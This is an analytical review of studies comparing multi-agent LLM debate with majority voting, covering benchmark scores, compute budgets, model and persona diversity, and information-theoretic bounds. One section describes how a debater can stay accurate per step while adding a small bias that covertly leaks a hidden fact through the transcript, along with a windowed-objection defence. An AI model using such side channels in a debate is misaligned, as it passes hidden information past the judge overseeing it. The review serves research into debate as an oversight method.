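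Small differences in these F2 scores may reflect how readily a method reports errors rather than how well it detects them. About 62% of the responses contain an error, so a rule that flagged every response without reading it would have a recall of 100% and an F2 score of about 89, higher than any average in the table. Differences in readiness to report errors don't fully explain competitive debate's poor results, however. It also trailed collaborative debate on F1, which weights precision and recall equally, by 3 to 44 points across six pairings in a single run.

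The experiment also tested prompts rather than incentives, since no model received a reward for winning, agreeing or being informative. Even in the collaborative version, the debaters defended opposite verdicts. Adding the rule that ends a debate when the opening verdicts agree improved competitive debate, but collaborative debate still did better for every pair.

The comparison at equal compute is more relevant to the dispute over voting. With GPT-4o mini and Llama, collaborative debate used about 14,700 tokens per response and scored higher than a vote of 14 samples from either model. A vote that pooled repeated samples from both models levelled off at an F2 score of about 82 by 28 calls. Collaborative debate scored about 86 in a single run at temperature zero and averaged between 83 and 84 over the ten runs, so it led the pooled vote by between one and four points.

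Results on mathematics were closer. Collaborative debate using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 16 calls per problem, scored 90.6% on GSM8K, compared with 90.8% for a vote of Qwen samples. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, debate scored 20.0% and the vote scored 13.3%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

All of these pairs combine different models, which can give each other evidence that copies of one model lack. Better prompts did not make two copies of GPT-4o mini more accurate than one. When both debaters and the judge were GPT-4o mini, collaborative debate scored 80.9, while a single agent scored 82.2. With a weaker Mistral model as the judge, the debate score fell to 74.4.

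### What else a transcript reveals

A debate can also reveal things that the judge never asked about. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can do this honestly while choosing evidence that also suggests the owners neglected maintenance.

They measure such side messages in the version of debate from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras in which Alice states a probability at each step and Bob can object. Let Q be a hidden fact with two possible values, +1 and −1. Alice estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ if Q is +1 or subtracts it if Q is −1. Each reported figure sets the chance that the next recorded bit, yₜ, is 1. If μ is the probability that an ideal reader currently gives to Q = +1, the round reveals at least

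I(Q;yₜ|history) ≥ (2/ln 2) × μ(1 − μ) × Δ²

The bound assumes that Bob has not objected so far, that Δ is at most one half, that the errors in Alice's honest estimates do not depend on Q, and that the reader knows how Alice adjusts her figures. For the debate as a whole, Holland and colleagues also assume that Q is uncertain at the start and that the true probability at each step lies between 1% and 99%. The guaranteed disclosure then grows in proportion to Δ² times the number of rounds, until it reaches a fixed share of the initial uncertainty about Q.

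If the bias is below about 1/2,400, Alice's chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the disputed computation's true chance of answering yes. But with a bias this small, the bound guarantees only about one eight-millionth of a bit per round, even when the reader is completely unsure about Q. If the two values of Q are equally likely at first, the theorem for the whole debate can guarantee about 0.27 bits after roughly 12 million rounds, each of which is a single step of a computation, such as one token.

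The choice between correct answers can reveal far more. In another of their examples, a program searches a list for any marked entry and returns one at random. If three quarters of the marked entries are in the second half of the list when a hidden fact is true, and one quarter when it is false, a single correct answer reveals about 0.19 bits of information on that fact.

Holland and colleagues conclude that a correct verdict and accurate individual reports do not determine what else a transcript conveys. Their bound gives a minimum for the information about Q. It does not limit the information about the answer Y, so it does not show whether debate is more accurate than a vote.

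Another proposed defence lets Bob object to a bias that persists over a window of W rounds, even if each report is accurate enough on its own. The smallest bias this can detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√W, but a longer window means the judge has to check more rounds. In the analysis, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose bias is large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time.

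## What have experiments with one model found at equal cost?

The fairest test of debate without a judge gives copies of one model a fixed number of calls and measures whether they do better by reading each other's answers or by casting more votes. Most studies instead compare a debate with a vote on the debaters' opening answers, which takes far fewer calls. The table gives the main results for same-model agents, averaged over each study's benchmarks. An exchange is one round in which the agents read each other's answers and answer again.

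| Study | Model | Debate | Calls (debate / vote) | Debate score | Vote score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 5 agents, 2 exchanges | 15 / 5 | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | 5 agents, 2 exchanges | 15 / 5 | 69.3% | 72.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 5 agents, 4 exchanges | 25 / 5 | 70.3% | 74.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | 5 agents, 4 exchanges | 25 / 5 | 66.7% | 68.5% |
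| Yang and colleagues | Average of three small models | 16 agents, 4 rounds | 64 / 16 | 65.5% | 65.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 4 agents, 3 exchanges | 16 / 20 | 74.8% | 71.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | OLMo3-7B | 4 agents, 3 exchanges | 16 / 20 | 60.1% | 58.2% |

Unequal budgets cannot explain this pattern. Debate lost to voting in two studies where it had three or five times as many calls, did about as well in Yang and colleagues' tests with four times as many, and won in the one study where it had fewer. Earlier comparisons with matched budgets also gave mixed results. Voting won in Huang and colleagues' test, the two methods did equally well in Ferreira and colleagues' test, and debate was slightly ahead in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*.

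### Five agents on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues connected five agents in three ways: every agent could read all the others, each could read only some of them, or a central agent could merge everyone's answers. They ran each version for two, three and five exchanges with both Qwen and Llama. None of these nine debate setups matched the vote's average with either model.

When all agents read each other, two exchanges worked best. Qwen averaged 73.8% after two exchanges, 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five. The setup with a central agent did worst, with Qwen averaging 65.5% to 66.7%, compared with 72.1% for a single agent.

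The table compares the vote with two exchanges among agents that all read each other.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen debate | Qwen vote | Llama debate | Llama vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 76.0% | 99.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 88.7% | 94.0% | 79.3% | 87.3% |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 80.5% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 82.0% |
| Formal Logic | 126 | 55.6% | 54.0% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
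| HellaSwag | 300 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 67.7% | 69.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 300 | 85.7% | 83.0% | 72.7% | 78.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 300 | 49.7% | 48.7% | 52.3% | 49.7% |

For Qwen, the vote's entire lead comes from 100 arithmetic questions. Without them, debate averages 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. Debate wins four of the five benchmarks that don't involve mathematics and ties the other, though it used three times as many calls. The vote's lead is clearer for Llama, where it stays 2.5 points ahead without the arithmetic questions and wins five of the seven benchmarks.

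The arithmetic result may reflect the set-up more than debate itself. The task is to evaluate expressions such as a + b × c + d − e ÷ f. A single Qwen agent got 81.4% right, and five agents got 99% right by majority vote, but their accuracy fell to 76% after they read each other's responses. Choi and colleagues limited every response to 512 tokens and told the debaters to put their final answer at the end, so an agent that first discusses four other solutions may reach the limit before it states its answer.

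The method used to extract answers can reverse the result of the comparison. Choi and colleagues asked agents to write the final answer in a fixed format so that a program could find it. They then repeated the GSM8K comparison with Du and colleagues' extraction method.

| Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K | Fixed format | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 87.1% | 66.2% |
| Debate, two exchanges | 88.7% | 75.3% |
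| Vote of five | 94.0% | 67.0% |

Debate loses by 5.3 points in one column and wins by 8.3 in the other. Choi and colleagues suspect that failures to read correct answers inflated some of the gains earlier papers credited to debate. They also cite *If Multi-Agent Debate Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Hangfan Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which found that debate does not consistently outperform single-agent methods.

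With larger models, the two methods score almost the same. With Qwen2.5-32B, voting scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate scored 94.0%, a difference of one question out of 300. On HellaSwag, both scored 86.7%. But a single 32B agent scored only 75.7% on GSM8K, compared with 87.1% for the 7B model. A larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at school mathematics, so the program probably failed to extract some of its answers.

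Choi and colleagues also tested three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks. After one exchange, debate scored 98.7% on arithmetic, compared with 99.7% for majority voting. Debate led 87.9% to 87.2% on CommonsenseQA, the methods tied on HellaSwag, and voting led by 0.3 points on HH-RLHF. Two more exchanges did not improve any of the debate scores.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same two small models and sampling settings, on a partly different set of benchmarks. Debate again scored lower than voting on GSM8K, with 84.7% against 90.8% for Qwen and 85.0% against 87.0% for Llama. Their vote of five did no better than a single Qwen agent on GSM8K, whereas Choi and colleagues' vote gained almost seven points over a single agent.

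### When there are only two agents

Most of these debates involve four or more agents, so part of any gain may come from the final vote rather than the discussion. Yang and colleagues report the clearest same-model results for two agents. They tested three small open models on the 126 Formal Logic questions. Two agents debated for four rounds, making eight calls in total.

| Model | Vote of two | Two-agent debate (8 calls) | Vote of eight |
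|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.1% | 31.0% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 45.2% | 24.6% | 41.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.7% | 34.9% | 32.5% |

With the same number of calls, debate answered 16 fewer questions correctly than majority voting when using Qwen and 21 fewer when using Llama, but three more when using Mistral. If ties were broken fairly, the first column also estimates how well each model does alone. Debate scored below that level for all three models. Llama's debate score is about what random guessing among four options would give.

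Yang and colleagues state that they matched the number of calls, but their tables compare a vote of N opening answers with a debate among N agents, which uses four times as many calls. In that comparison, Mistral's debates beat its votes in groups of 4, 8, 12 and 16 agents. When each method used 16 calls, a debate among four Mistral agents scored 35.7% and a vote of 16 answers scored 42.1%. The vote also won at 16 calls for the other two models, by 14 points for Qwen and 20 for Llama.

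Some of these low scores may again come from answers the scoring program failed to read. In the same experiment, two gpt-5-mini agents scored 0.0% by vote and 0.8% after debate. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the program was probably missing nearly all of that model's answers. Two gpt-4.1-mini agents scored a more plausible 46.8% by vote and 46.0% after debate.

The "homogeneous" agents in Yang and colleagues' main table shared a prompt but came from a pool of three models, so its comparisons of two-agent debate with voting are not same-model results. Debate beat a vote of two on two of the seven tasks, scoring 84.9% to 78.6% on ARC and 58.7% to 51.6% on WinoGrande. The vote won the other five by between 1.5 and 12 points, and averaged 3.5 points higher across all seven. A vote of eight came close to debate on the two tasks debate had won, with 84.1% on ARC and 57.9% on WinoGrande.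 The scores fit tests of 126 questions, in which case debate led the vote of eight by one question on each.

When all agents shared a model, debate scored 81.6% on ARC and voting scored 81.3%. Across all seven tasks, each method's best average for any group size was 65.5%. On Formal Logic, debates among 16 agents scored 6.3 points lower than votes among 16, averaged over the three models. If the seven tasks count equally, debate must have been about 1.2 points ahead on the other six, but it used four times as many calls as voting.

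### A win for debate at equal calls

Zhao and colleagues come closest to a matched budget. They compare a majority vote over 20 answers with a debate in which four agents answer, then read each other's answers three times, using 16 calls in total. For Qwen3-4B, debate leads by 3.2 points on an average of eight scores, one for each of three large tests and five MMLU-Redux subjects.

This average gives each 60-question MMLU-Redux subject the same weight as the 739 questions from AMC12, a school mathematics competition. On the subject labelled "Moral", majority voting scored 30% and debate 50%, which accounts for 2.5 points of debate's 3.2-point lead. The table gives the number of correct answers instead of the average.

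| Test | Questions | Qwen vote | Qwen debate | OLMo vote | OLMo debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC12 | 739 | 674 | 685 | 643 | 638 |
| MATH500 | 300 | 277 | 275 | 265 | 256 |
| GPQA | 346 | 170 | 181 | 123 | 136 |
| Moral | 60 | 18 | 30 | 15 | 14 |
| Chemistry | 60 | 42 | 43 | 30 | 29 |
| Computer science | 60 | 49 | 48 | 37 | 41 |
| Accounting | 60 | 45 | 46 | 34 | 40 |
| Medicine | 60 | 50 | 50 | 37 | 38 |
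| **Total** | **1,685** | **1,325** | **1,358** | **1,184** | **1,192** |

When every question counts equally, debate leads by 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.5 for OLMo. Without the Moral questions, debate's lead for Qwen falls to 1.3 points.

Chance could explain some of these leads. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, debate changed the opening vote's answer from right to wrong, or the reverse, on about 9% of questions. If debate differs from a vote of 20 about as often, two equally good methods would typically end up about 12 questions apart by chance. Qwen's lead of 33 questions is well above that. The lead of 21 without the Moral questions is less convincing, and OLMo's lead of eight could easily be chance.

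Zhao and colleagues later ran debate five more times with different random seeds, but did not repeat the vote. Debate averaged 76.7% with Qwen and 62.4% with OLMo, which would widen its leads over the vote to 5.1 and 4.2 points. Almost all of debate's lead with Qwen again comes from the Moral questions, on which it now averaged 67.7%. On the other seven scores, debate leads by an average of half a point.

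The Moral result is also hard to trust because the vote's 30% is suspiciously low. When Zhao and colleagues took a vote among agents with slightly altered weights, it scored 70% on the same questions. A few more runs of the ordinary vote would show whether 30% is typical. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 50% to 67.7%, though, because changing the seed moved debate's score on this subject by only about 1.5 points.

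For OLMo, the repeated runs gained most on chemistry, computer science and medicine, where debate scored 10 to 11 points higher than the single vote run. The vote still scored higher on both mathematics tests. Debate's wider average lead therefore depends on three sets of 60 questions.

Debate plausibly still beats voting for Qwen, because extra votes helped so little. A majority vote over the four debaters' opening answers was correct 1,315 times. Using 20 votes instead of four added ten correct answers, while three exchanges between the debaters added 43.

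With the lengths used in earlier examples, an agent reads the question and four 300-token answers for each revision, so the whole debate uses 20,800 tokens, a budget that would cover 52 votes. The true total would be lower because Zhao and colleagues shortened the answers that agents read from each other. If 16 extra votes added only ten correct answers, another 32 votes would probably not add the 33 needed to catch up.

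### Choosing more varied opening answers

Copies of one model often start with the same answer, which gives them little to debate. Zhu and colleagues tried to fix this without changing the model or its prompt. They sampled ten answers, chose five that included as many different answers as possible, and started the debate from those.

This raised the share of questions with at least one correct opening answer from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama. The final scores improved less. Qwen averaged 74.9% over six benchmarks, compared with 70.3% for ordinary debate and 74.3% for a vote of five. Llama averaged 69.5%, compared with 66.7% for ordinary debate and 68.5% for the vote.

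The debate therefore gained about one point or less over the vote, while using 30 calls (ten for the opening answers and 20 for the exchanges) to the vote's five. A vote on all ten opening answers would have been a natural comparison. Choosing answers for their variety also discards useful evidence. If eight of the ten answers agree, the selection hides much of that agreement from the debaters.

Zhu and colleagues also trained agents to state their confidence and take account of each other's. The trained Qwen agents averaged 75.5% after debate, or 76.0% when they also started from more varied answers. The trained Llama agents averaged 70.9% without the varied start and 70.8% with it. All four averages were higher than the vote's, but the vote used untrained models, so some of the gain may come from the training, which rewarded correct answers as well as well-calibrated confidence.

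As a control, Zhu and colleagues trained another Qwen model to pick the best answer, without the reward for accurate confidence. Starting from varied answers, it averaged 74.0%, two points below the model trained with both rewards. This suggests that the confidence training helped beyond the practice at debating. The experiment doesn't show how well the trained models would have done in a vote.

### Why the results disagree

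The type of question explains part of the disagreement. The table gives debate's score minus the vote's, in percentage points, on the six tests that appear in two of the three studies shown. Each cell lists Qwen first, then Llama (OLMo in Zhao and colleagues' study).

| Test | Choi and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −5.3, −8.0 | −6.1, −2.0 | – |
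| Professional medicine | +1.1, −3.3 | −7.2, −3.7 | – |
| HellaSwag | 0.0, −1.7 | −6.4, −1.9 | – |
| CommonsenseQA | +2.7, −5.3 | −8.1, −3.0 | – |
| Formal Logic | +1.6, +0.8 | +2.3, +1.2 | – |
| GPQA | – | +0.4, +2.6 | +3.2, +3.8 |

Debate lost 13 of the 16 comparisons on the first four tests, but won all eight on Formal Logic and GPQA, the two hardest. Some of the wins are tiny. A 0.8-point lead on Formal Logic is one question, and the GPQA leads shrank to 1.3 and 0.3 points in Zhao and colleagues' repeated runs. Still, the pattern fits Zhu and colleagues' comparison of 62 sets of questions, where debate tended to gain more on the harder ones.

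Debate has more room to improve on the opening vote when the test is harder. On MATH500, the opening vote of Zhao and colleagues' Qwen agents scored 91.3%, and at least one of the four answers was correct on 93.3% of the questions. That left only two points to recover, and five exchanges produced no net gain. On GPQA, the corresponding figures were 47.1% and 67.6%, a gap of more than 20 points, and debate gained about five points. Tests that the model already nearly solves are therefore a poor way to judge whether debate works.

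Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the greater variety of opening answers on hard questions. But across individual questions, the correlation between variety and debate's gain was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. With 26,624 observations, both correlations are statistically significant, but variety accounts for at most half a percent of the variance in gain.

Implementation can matter more than the choice between debate and voting. On the same 126 Formal Logic questions, debate among copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.6% with five agents in Choi and colleagues' study, but 28.6% with eight agents in Yang and colleagues' study. This 27-point gap is larger than any difference between debate and voting on these questions in either study. Choi and colleagues also report two scores for what appears to be the same debate, 55.6% in one table and 52.4% in another.

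The wording of the agents' instructions had a smaller effect. Zhao and colleagues normally told agents to verify their answer against the others, but also tried simply telling them to compare solutions and revise if needed. Ordinary Qwen debates averaged 77.9% over five benchmarks with the usual instruction and 78.1% with the simpler one. On single benchmarks the scores differed by up to 2.5 points in either direction, about as much as many of the reported gains from debate.

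The number of exchanges affects accuracy in some experiments but not in others. In Zhao and colleagues' ordinary Qwen debates, the vote's accuracy stayed between 77.8% and 78.1% after each of the second to fifth exchanges, so their decision to report the third hardly affects the result. In Choi and colleagues' Qwen debates, going from two exchanges to five lowered accuracy by more than three points.

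Tie-breaking probably explains little of debate's advantage in Zhao and colleagues' results. Five exchanges between ordinary Qwen agents cut ties from 7.3% of questions to 0.8%, but having a judge settle the initial ties gained far less than the full debate did. Ties mattered more in Li, Liu and Yuen's comparison of debate with solitary revision.

Token use also depends on whether every question is debated. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* describes a method that starts a debate only when a leading agent is uncertain, as measured by the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer. One agent then challenges the answer, and another may offer support if the leader remains unsure. The paper reports that the method scored higher than voting and ordinary debate on every task while using 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent. The method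 also allows agents of different sizes and can refer a question to an "expert", so the gain may not come from copies of one model reading each other's answers.

A more capable model might be better at recognizing a correct argument. Zhao and colleagues found that debate did not improve on the opening vote for Qwen2.5-3B, but did for the newer Qwen3-4B. But they averaged the older model's results over four benchmarks and the newer model's over only GPQA and MMLU-Redux, the two on which debate helped Qwen3-4B most. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the questions.

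Choi and colleagues tested GPT-4, which was stronger than either of the other two models, and found that debate gave it no overall advantage. But GPT-4 already scored above 87% on three of the four benchmarks, which left little room for improvement. Most of the evidence for and against same-model debate comes from models with three to eight billion parameters. This evidence does not show how current reasoning models would do on questions they still often get wrong.

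## Do different models, prompts or outside evidence raise the limit?

Copies of one model cannot provide more information about an answer than their shared weights contain. A different model, a search result or the output of a program can raise that limit, while a new prompt can only help a model get closer to it. A higher limit also helps voting, so diversity favours debate only if it improves debate more than it improves a vote among the same agents.

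### How evidence adds up across channels

Yang and colleagues attribute the benefit of diversity to having more "effective channels", meaning independent sources of evidence within a transcript. Two agents supply two channels if they reason differently, but only one if they reason in nearly the same way.

Their model treats the answer as a set of hidden pieces of evidence. Together the pieces determine the answer, they are independent of each other given the question, and their combined uncertainty equals H(Y|X). Each channel reveals each piece with probability α, independently of the other channels, and a revealed piece is then known for certain. All K channels miss a given piece with probability (1 − α)^K, so on average

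uncertainty left after K channels ≤ (1 − α)^K × H(Y|X)

A question with four equally likely options starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. If α is 0.3, at most 1.4 bits remain after one channel, 0.98 after two, 0.48 after four and 0.12 after eight. If α were 0.5, at most 0.50 bits would remain after two channels, about the same as after four channels with α at 0.3.

A channel in this model either reveals a piece correctly or reveals nothing, so the model leaves out the shared misconceptions that make a vote settle on a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues say real plateaus occur because K stops growing. But the model has no rule for calculating K from a group's setup, so it can't predict where a plateau will occur, only describe it afterward.

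They also compare designs by the product αK, because (1 − α)^K is never more than e^(−αK). This can favour the wrong design. If the channels reveal only the pieces themselves, four channels with α = 0.25 have a product of 1 and recover about 68% of the evidence, while one channel with α = 0.9 has a product of 0.9 and recovers 90%.

Nothing in the model depends on whether the channels come from a vote or a debate.

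### Estimating channels from similar wording

Nobody can count K directly without knowing the correct answer, so Yang and colleagues estimate it with K*, the embedding-based score on which identical agents got about 1.2 on ARC. They scale all the embeddings to the same length and put the similarity of every pair into a table. After dividing the table by the sum of its diagonal, they calculate its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1 and show how the outputs spread over independent directions. The score is

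K* = 2^H, where H = −Σ λⱼ log₂ λⱼ

For two outputs with similarity c, the eigenvalues are (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2. K* is 1 for identical outputs, 2 for unrelated outputs, and 1.22 for outputs with a similarity of 0.9.

K* measures variety of meaning, so two agents that make unrelated mistakes can score higher than two that find the same correct proof. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that K* does not measure task-relevant information.

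In their voting results on ARC, giving copies of one model different personas raised K* by 0.149 and accuracy by 0.2 points, while mixing models raised K* by 0.044 and accuracy by 2.5 points. A designer who relied on K* would therefore have chosen personas, which improved accuracy less.

K* was still somewhat correlated with accuracy across all settings (0.39, or 0.23 with a different embedding model). Group size and type of diversity explained 6% of the variation in accuracy, and adding K* raised this to 21%. Calculating K* only from the agents that answered correctly raised the figure to 39%, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that variety among correct solutions drives performance.

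Part of that last link may be built into the measure, because K* tends to rise with the number of outputs. Two outputs with a similarity of 0.9 score 1.22, while eight outputs with the same pairwise similarity score 1.60. The score for correct agents can therefore rise when more agents are right, even if their solutions are no more varied. Calculating that score also requires the correct answers, so nobody could use it to choose agents for a new question.

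### Four levels of diversity

Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of group on seven benchmarks, using Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with seven or eight billion parameters. The table gives the smallest group that matched sixteen identical agents, and the best average accuracy at any group size.

| Agents | Smallest matching vote | Best vote | Smallest matching debate | Best debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
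| Same model, same prompt | 16 | 65.5% | 16 | 65.5% |
| Same model, different personas | 8 | 66.0% | 12 | 66.1% |
| Different models, same prompt | 4 | 71.5% | 4 | 71.3% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% | 2 | 77.4% |

Two fully diverse agents scored 67.7% by vote, compared with 65.3% for sixteen identical ones. In debate, the figures were 67.9% and 65.5%.

If a coin toss settles ties, a two-agent vote is only as accurate as the average of its two agents' answers, so complementary errors cannot explain its advantage over identical agents. That advantage must come from better individual answers, the choice of two models from the three, the tie-breaking rule or chance. The score for identical agents is averaged over all three models, including the weakest.

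Diversity helps voting about as much as it helps debate. On ARC, full diversity raised voting's accuracy from 81.3% to 87.5% and debate's from 81.6% to 85.9%. Debate's best overall average is half a percentage point higher than voting's, but debate used four times as many model calls with the same number of agents.

Even that half-point lead is doubtful, because the best vote's individual task scores average 78.5%, not the 76.9% given in the summary, while the debate scores match the summary. According to the task scores, adding personas to a mixed-model group raised both methods' scores by an average of 5.2 points across the five group sizes.

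Yang and colleagues report that on Formal Logic, a debate among eight agents using a mix of models scored 53.2%, against 38.9% for the best single-model debate, a gain of 14.3 points. The agents in both debates had personas. A vote among four copies of Qwen with personas scored 54.0%, and so did a vote among four copies of Llama. Each vote answered one more question correctly than the mixed debate and used four calls instead of 32. Mixing models also helped voting, which reached 57.9% with twelve agents.

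### Making one model differ from itself

A persona is an instruction, such as "You are a careful logician", that contains no information about the answer. If whoever assigns the personas doesn't know the answer, the transcript still depends only on the question, the weights and chance, so the limit set by the weights, I(θ;Y|X), stays the same. A persona can still change which answer the model gives most often, and so raise the accuracy of a large vote.

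Some gains from personas may not come from better reasoning. On Formal Logic, personas raised the voting accuracy of two gpt-5-mini agents from 0% to 35.7%, probably because the scoring program could read more of their answers.

Choi and colleagues also gave agents different personas, using sets that an existing method had selected for college mathematics and clinical knowledge. Voting still mostly matched debate.

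Zhao and colleagues instead used variants with small random changes to their weights, chosen so that some answered correctly where others failed. Suppose that, of ten practice questions, variant A gets questions 1 to 7 right, B gets 1 to 6, and C gets only 7 to 9. At least one of A and C is right on nine questions, compared with seven for A and B, so choosing by coverage pairs A with C even though B has a higher score than C.

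Random noise contains no information about the answer, so it adds no knowledge. The noise may bring out something the original model knew but rarely used, or damage something the model did well. Choosing the variants that answer correctly adds a little outside information, because it uses an answer key. For example, picking four variants from a pool of 100 conveys at most 22 bits in total, which is too little to teach a model many facts.

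Zhao and colleagues also tried selecting variants without an answer key, favouring those that gave widely shared answers across the practice questions. The method adds no outside information, but it can reward a mistake that most variants make.

The next table adds these variants to the earlier comparison of 20-answer votes with 16-call debates. For the last column, the researchers chose the variants by their coverage, which they measured with an answer key.

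| Model | Ordinary vote | Vote with altered weights | Ordinary debate | Debate with altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.6% | 75.5% | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 58.2% | 60.7% | 60.1% | 62.6% |

With altered weights, Qwen's score rose by 3.9 points under voting and 2.2 under debate, so debate's lead shrank from 3.2 points to 1.5. OLMo's score rose by 2.5 points under both methods.

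Qwen's gains depend on the 60 "Moral" questions, on which the ordinary vote scored suspiciously low. Without them, altered weights lower Qwen's score from 77.5% to 76.3% in voting and from 78.3% to 77.6% in debate. OLMo still gains 2.4 points in voting and 1.2 in debate. In five repeated runs on all the questions, debates with altered weights beat ordinary debates by an average of 1.5 points for Qwen and 2.0 for OLMo. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the votes, so these runs don't show whether altered weights help debate more than voting.

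### Combining models that know different things

Two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂ can together supply up to I(θ₁,θ₂;Y|X) of information about Y, at least as much as either could alone. A second model can therefore add knowledge, unlike a persona. It can also make the agents less likely to share errors, though different models often make the same mistakes.

In principle, debate could make better use of this knowledge than a vote. In the two-town example, if each model knew the position of only one town, their vote would be a guess, but they could answer the question after a single exchange. In most benchmark questions, the necessary facts aren't split between the models in this way.

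Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tried mixing models after debates between copies of one model gave disappointing results. They had tested five debate designs with four models on nine benchmarks. No design significantly beat a single step-by-step answer in more than a fifth of the 36 model-benchmark combinations. With GPT-4o mini, a majority vote also beat Du and colleagues' revision debate on six of the seven benchmarks where the researchers could apply voting.

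They then had each debating agent draw a model at random for each response. In the main test, each call went to GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B with equal probability. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that this beat the average of the two single-model debates in every design tested. Mixing also beat the better single-model debate in three designs, but did worse than it in a fourth, AgentVerse. So part of the apparent gain comes from comparing the mixture with an average that includes a weaker model.

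Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also points out that the experiment does not compare mixed-model debate with any vote. The results support mixing models once someone has decided to use debate, but they don't show that the discussion is worthwhile. *ARMOR-MAD* (2026) describes a more direct control, which collects the different models' opening answers and takes a vote without any exchange. This vote still uses fewer calls than the debate.

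Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting using the same models and the same number of calls. Teams of three small models debated for three rounds, while the vote used nine answers from the same models in the same proportions. Debate did not beat the vote. Where mixing models had raised a poor score, the vote gained 16.4 points and debate gained 13.5. The vote gained at least ten points in 22 settings where debate did not, while debate did so in only four settings where the vote did not.

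The debating agents used a range of temperatures and the voters did not, but Ferreira and colleagues found that this difference changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. They recommend a vote among different small models, which substantially beat the best single model and cost less than debate. Their test used 100 problems and does not show how larger models would do on questions that require each model to contribute a different fact.

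### Reading the source again

Outside evidence can help only if it survives the discussion. The bound that Shin derives in *The Reasoning Trap* covers agents that read a source text E, such as the abstract of a scientific paper, only at the start. If O⁰ stands for their opening answers, O¹ for their answers after one exchange, and so on, the debate forms a chain:

E → O⁰ → O¹ → O² → …

When each round depends only on the last, as in this Markov chain, information about the source cannot grow: I(E;Oᵗ⁺¹) ≤ I(E;Oᵗ).

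Suppose an abstract says whether a drug worked, with both results equally likely. An agent reports the result correctly 90% of the time, and in each later round another agent repeats the latest report with the same reliability. The first report carries 0.53 bits of information about the result in the abstract, the second 0.32 and the third 0.20. If an agent instead rereads the abstract and adds a fresh report to the first, the two together carry 0.74 bits.

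Shin proves a matching result for this second case. If every round keeps the earlier answers and adds text written with access to the source, the information about the source cannot fall. It rises whenever the added text contains something new about the source.

Most debates repeat the question in every round, so the Markov assumption fails whenever the question includes the abstract. The assumption is more realistic for a system that removes a long document from the prompt after the opening round to save space.

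Shin also applies the argument to a single agent's chain of reasoning, because the source appears only once, at the start. But a language model computes each new token from everything in its context, which normally still includes the source. The agent can therefore recover a detail it has not yet mentioned.

Shin argues that mixing different models in a debate can change how fast information is lost but can't turn the loss into a gain. This holds if the later models know nothing about the source except what they learn from the answers. A model that had learned the lost finding in training could put it back into the discussion.

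### Accuracy and support are different measures

Shin's experiments measure whether an explanation is supported by evidence, separately from whether the final verdict is correct. A language model splits the explanation into N small claims. For each claim, a program compares every passage of the source, giving a similarity score if the passage implies the claim and zero if it does not. The best passage determines the claim's score sᵢ, and the support score is the average:

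support = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

An explanation whose four claims score 0.8, 0.7, 0 and 0 has a support score of 0.375, whether or not its verdict is right. Shin acknowledges that the score does not estimate I(E;Oᵗ), so a fall in support, even if consistent with the theorem, cannot confirm that the theorem's assumptions hold.

The table gives results for GPT-4o on 300 scientific claims.

| Method | Accuracy | Support |
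|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 58.8% | 0.349 |
| Single answer with retrieved passages | 48.1% | 0.301 |
| Debate (SocraSynth) | 48.1% | 0.213 |
| Debate with retrieved passages | 49.4% | 0.204 |
| Debate ending in a bare majority verdict | 53.6% | 0.006 |
| Self-questioning without consulting the source again | 35.3% | 0.308 |
| Questioning with answers checked against the source | 48.2% | 0.343 |

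In the last method, one agent proposes an explanation, another asks questions about its weak points, and a checker looks for the answers in the source. This restored support to 98% of the single-answer level, but accuracy remained more than ten points lower. A self-refinement method had a support score of 0.333 and was right only 21.1% of the time. A verdict can therefore be wrong even when its explanation is well supported.

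Among the questioning methods, consulting the source seems to improve accuracy. The version that checked answers against the source was 12.9 points more accurate than the version that relied on the model's own answers. The two procedures also differ in other ways, so the source may not account for the whole difference.

The support score of 0.006 is misleading as evidence against debate because that debate ended with a verdict of about 30 characters, which left almost no claims to check. A majority vote without discussion would score just as badly if it reported only its verdict.

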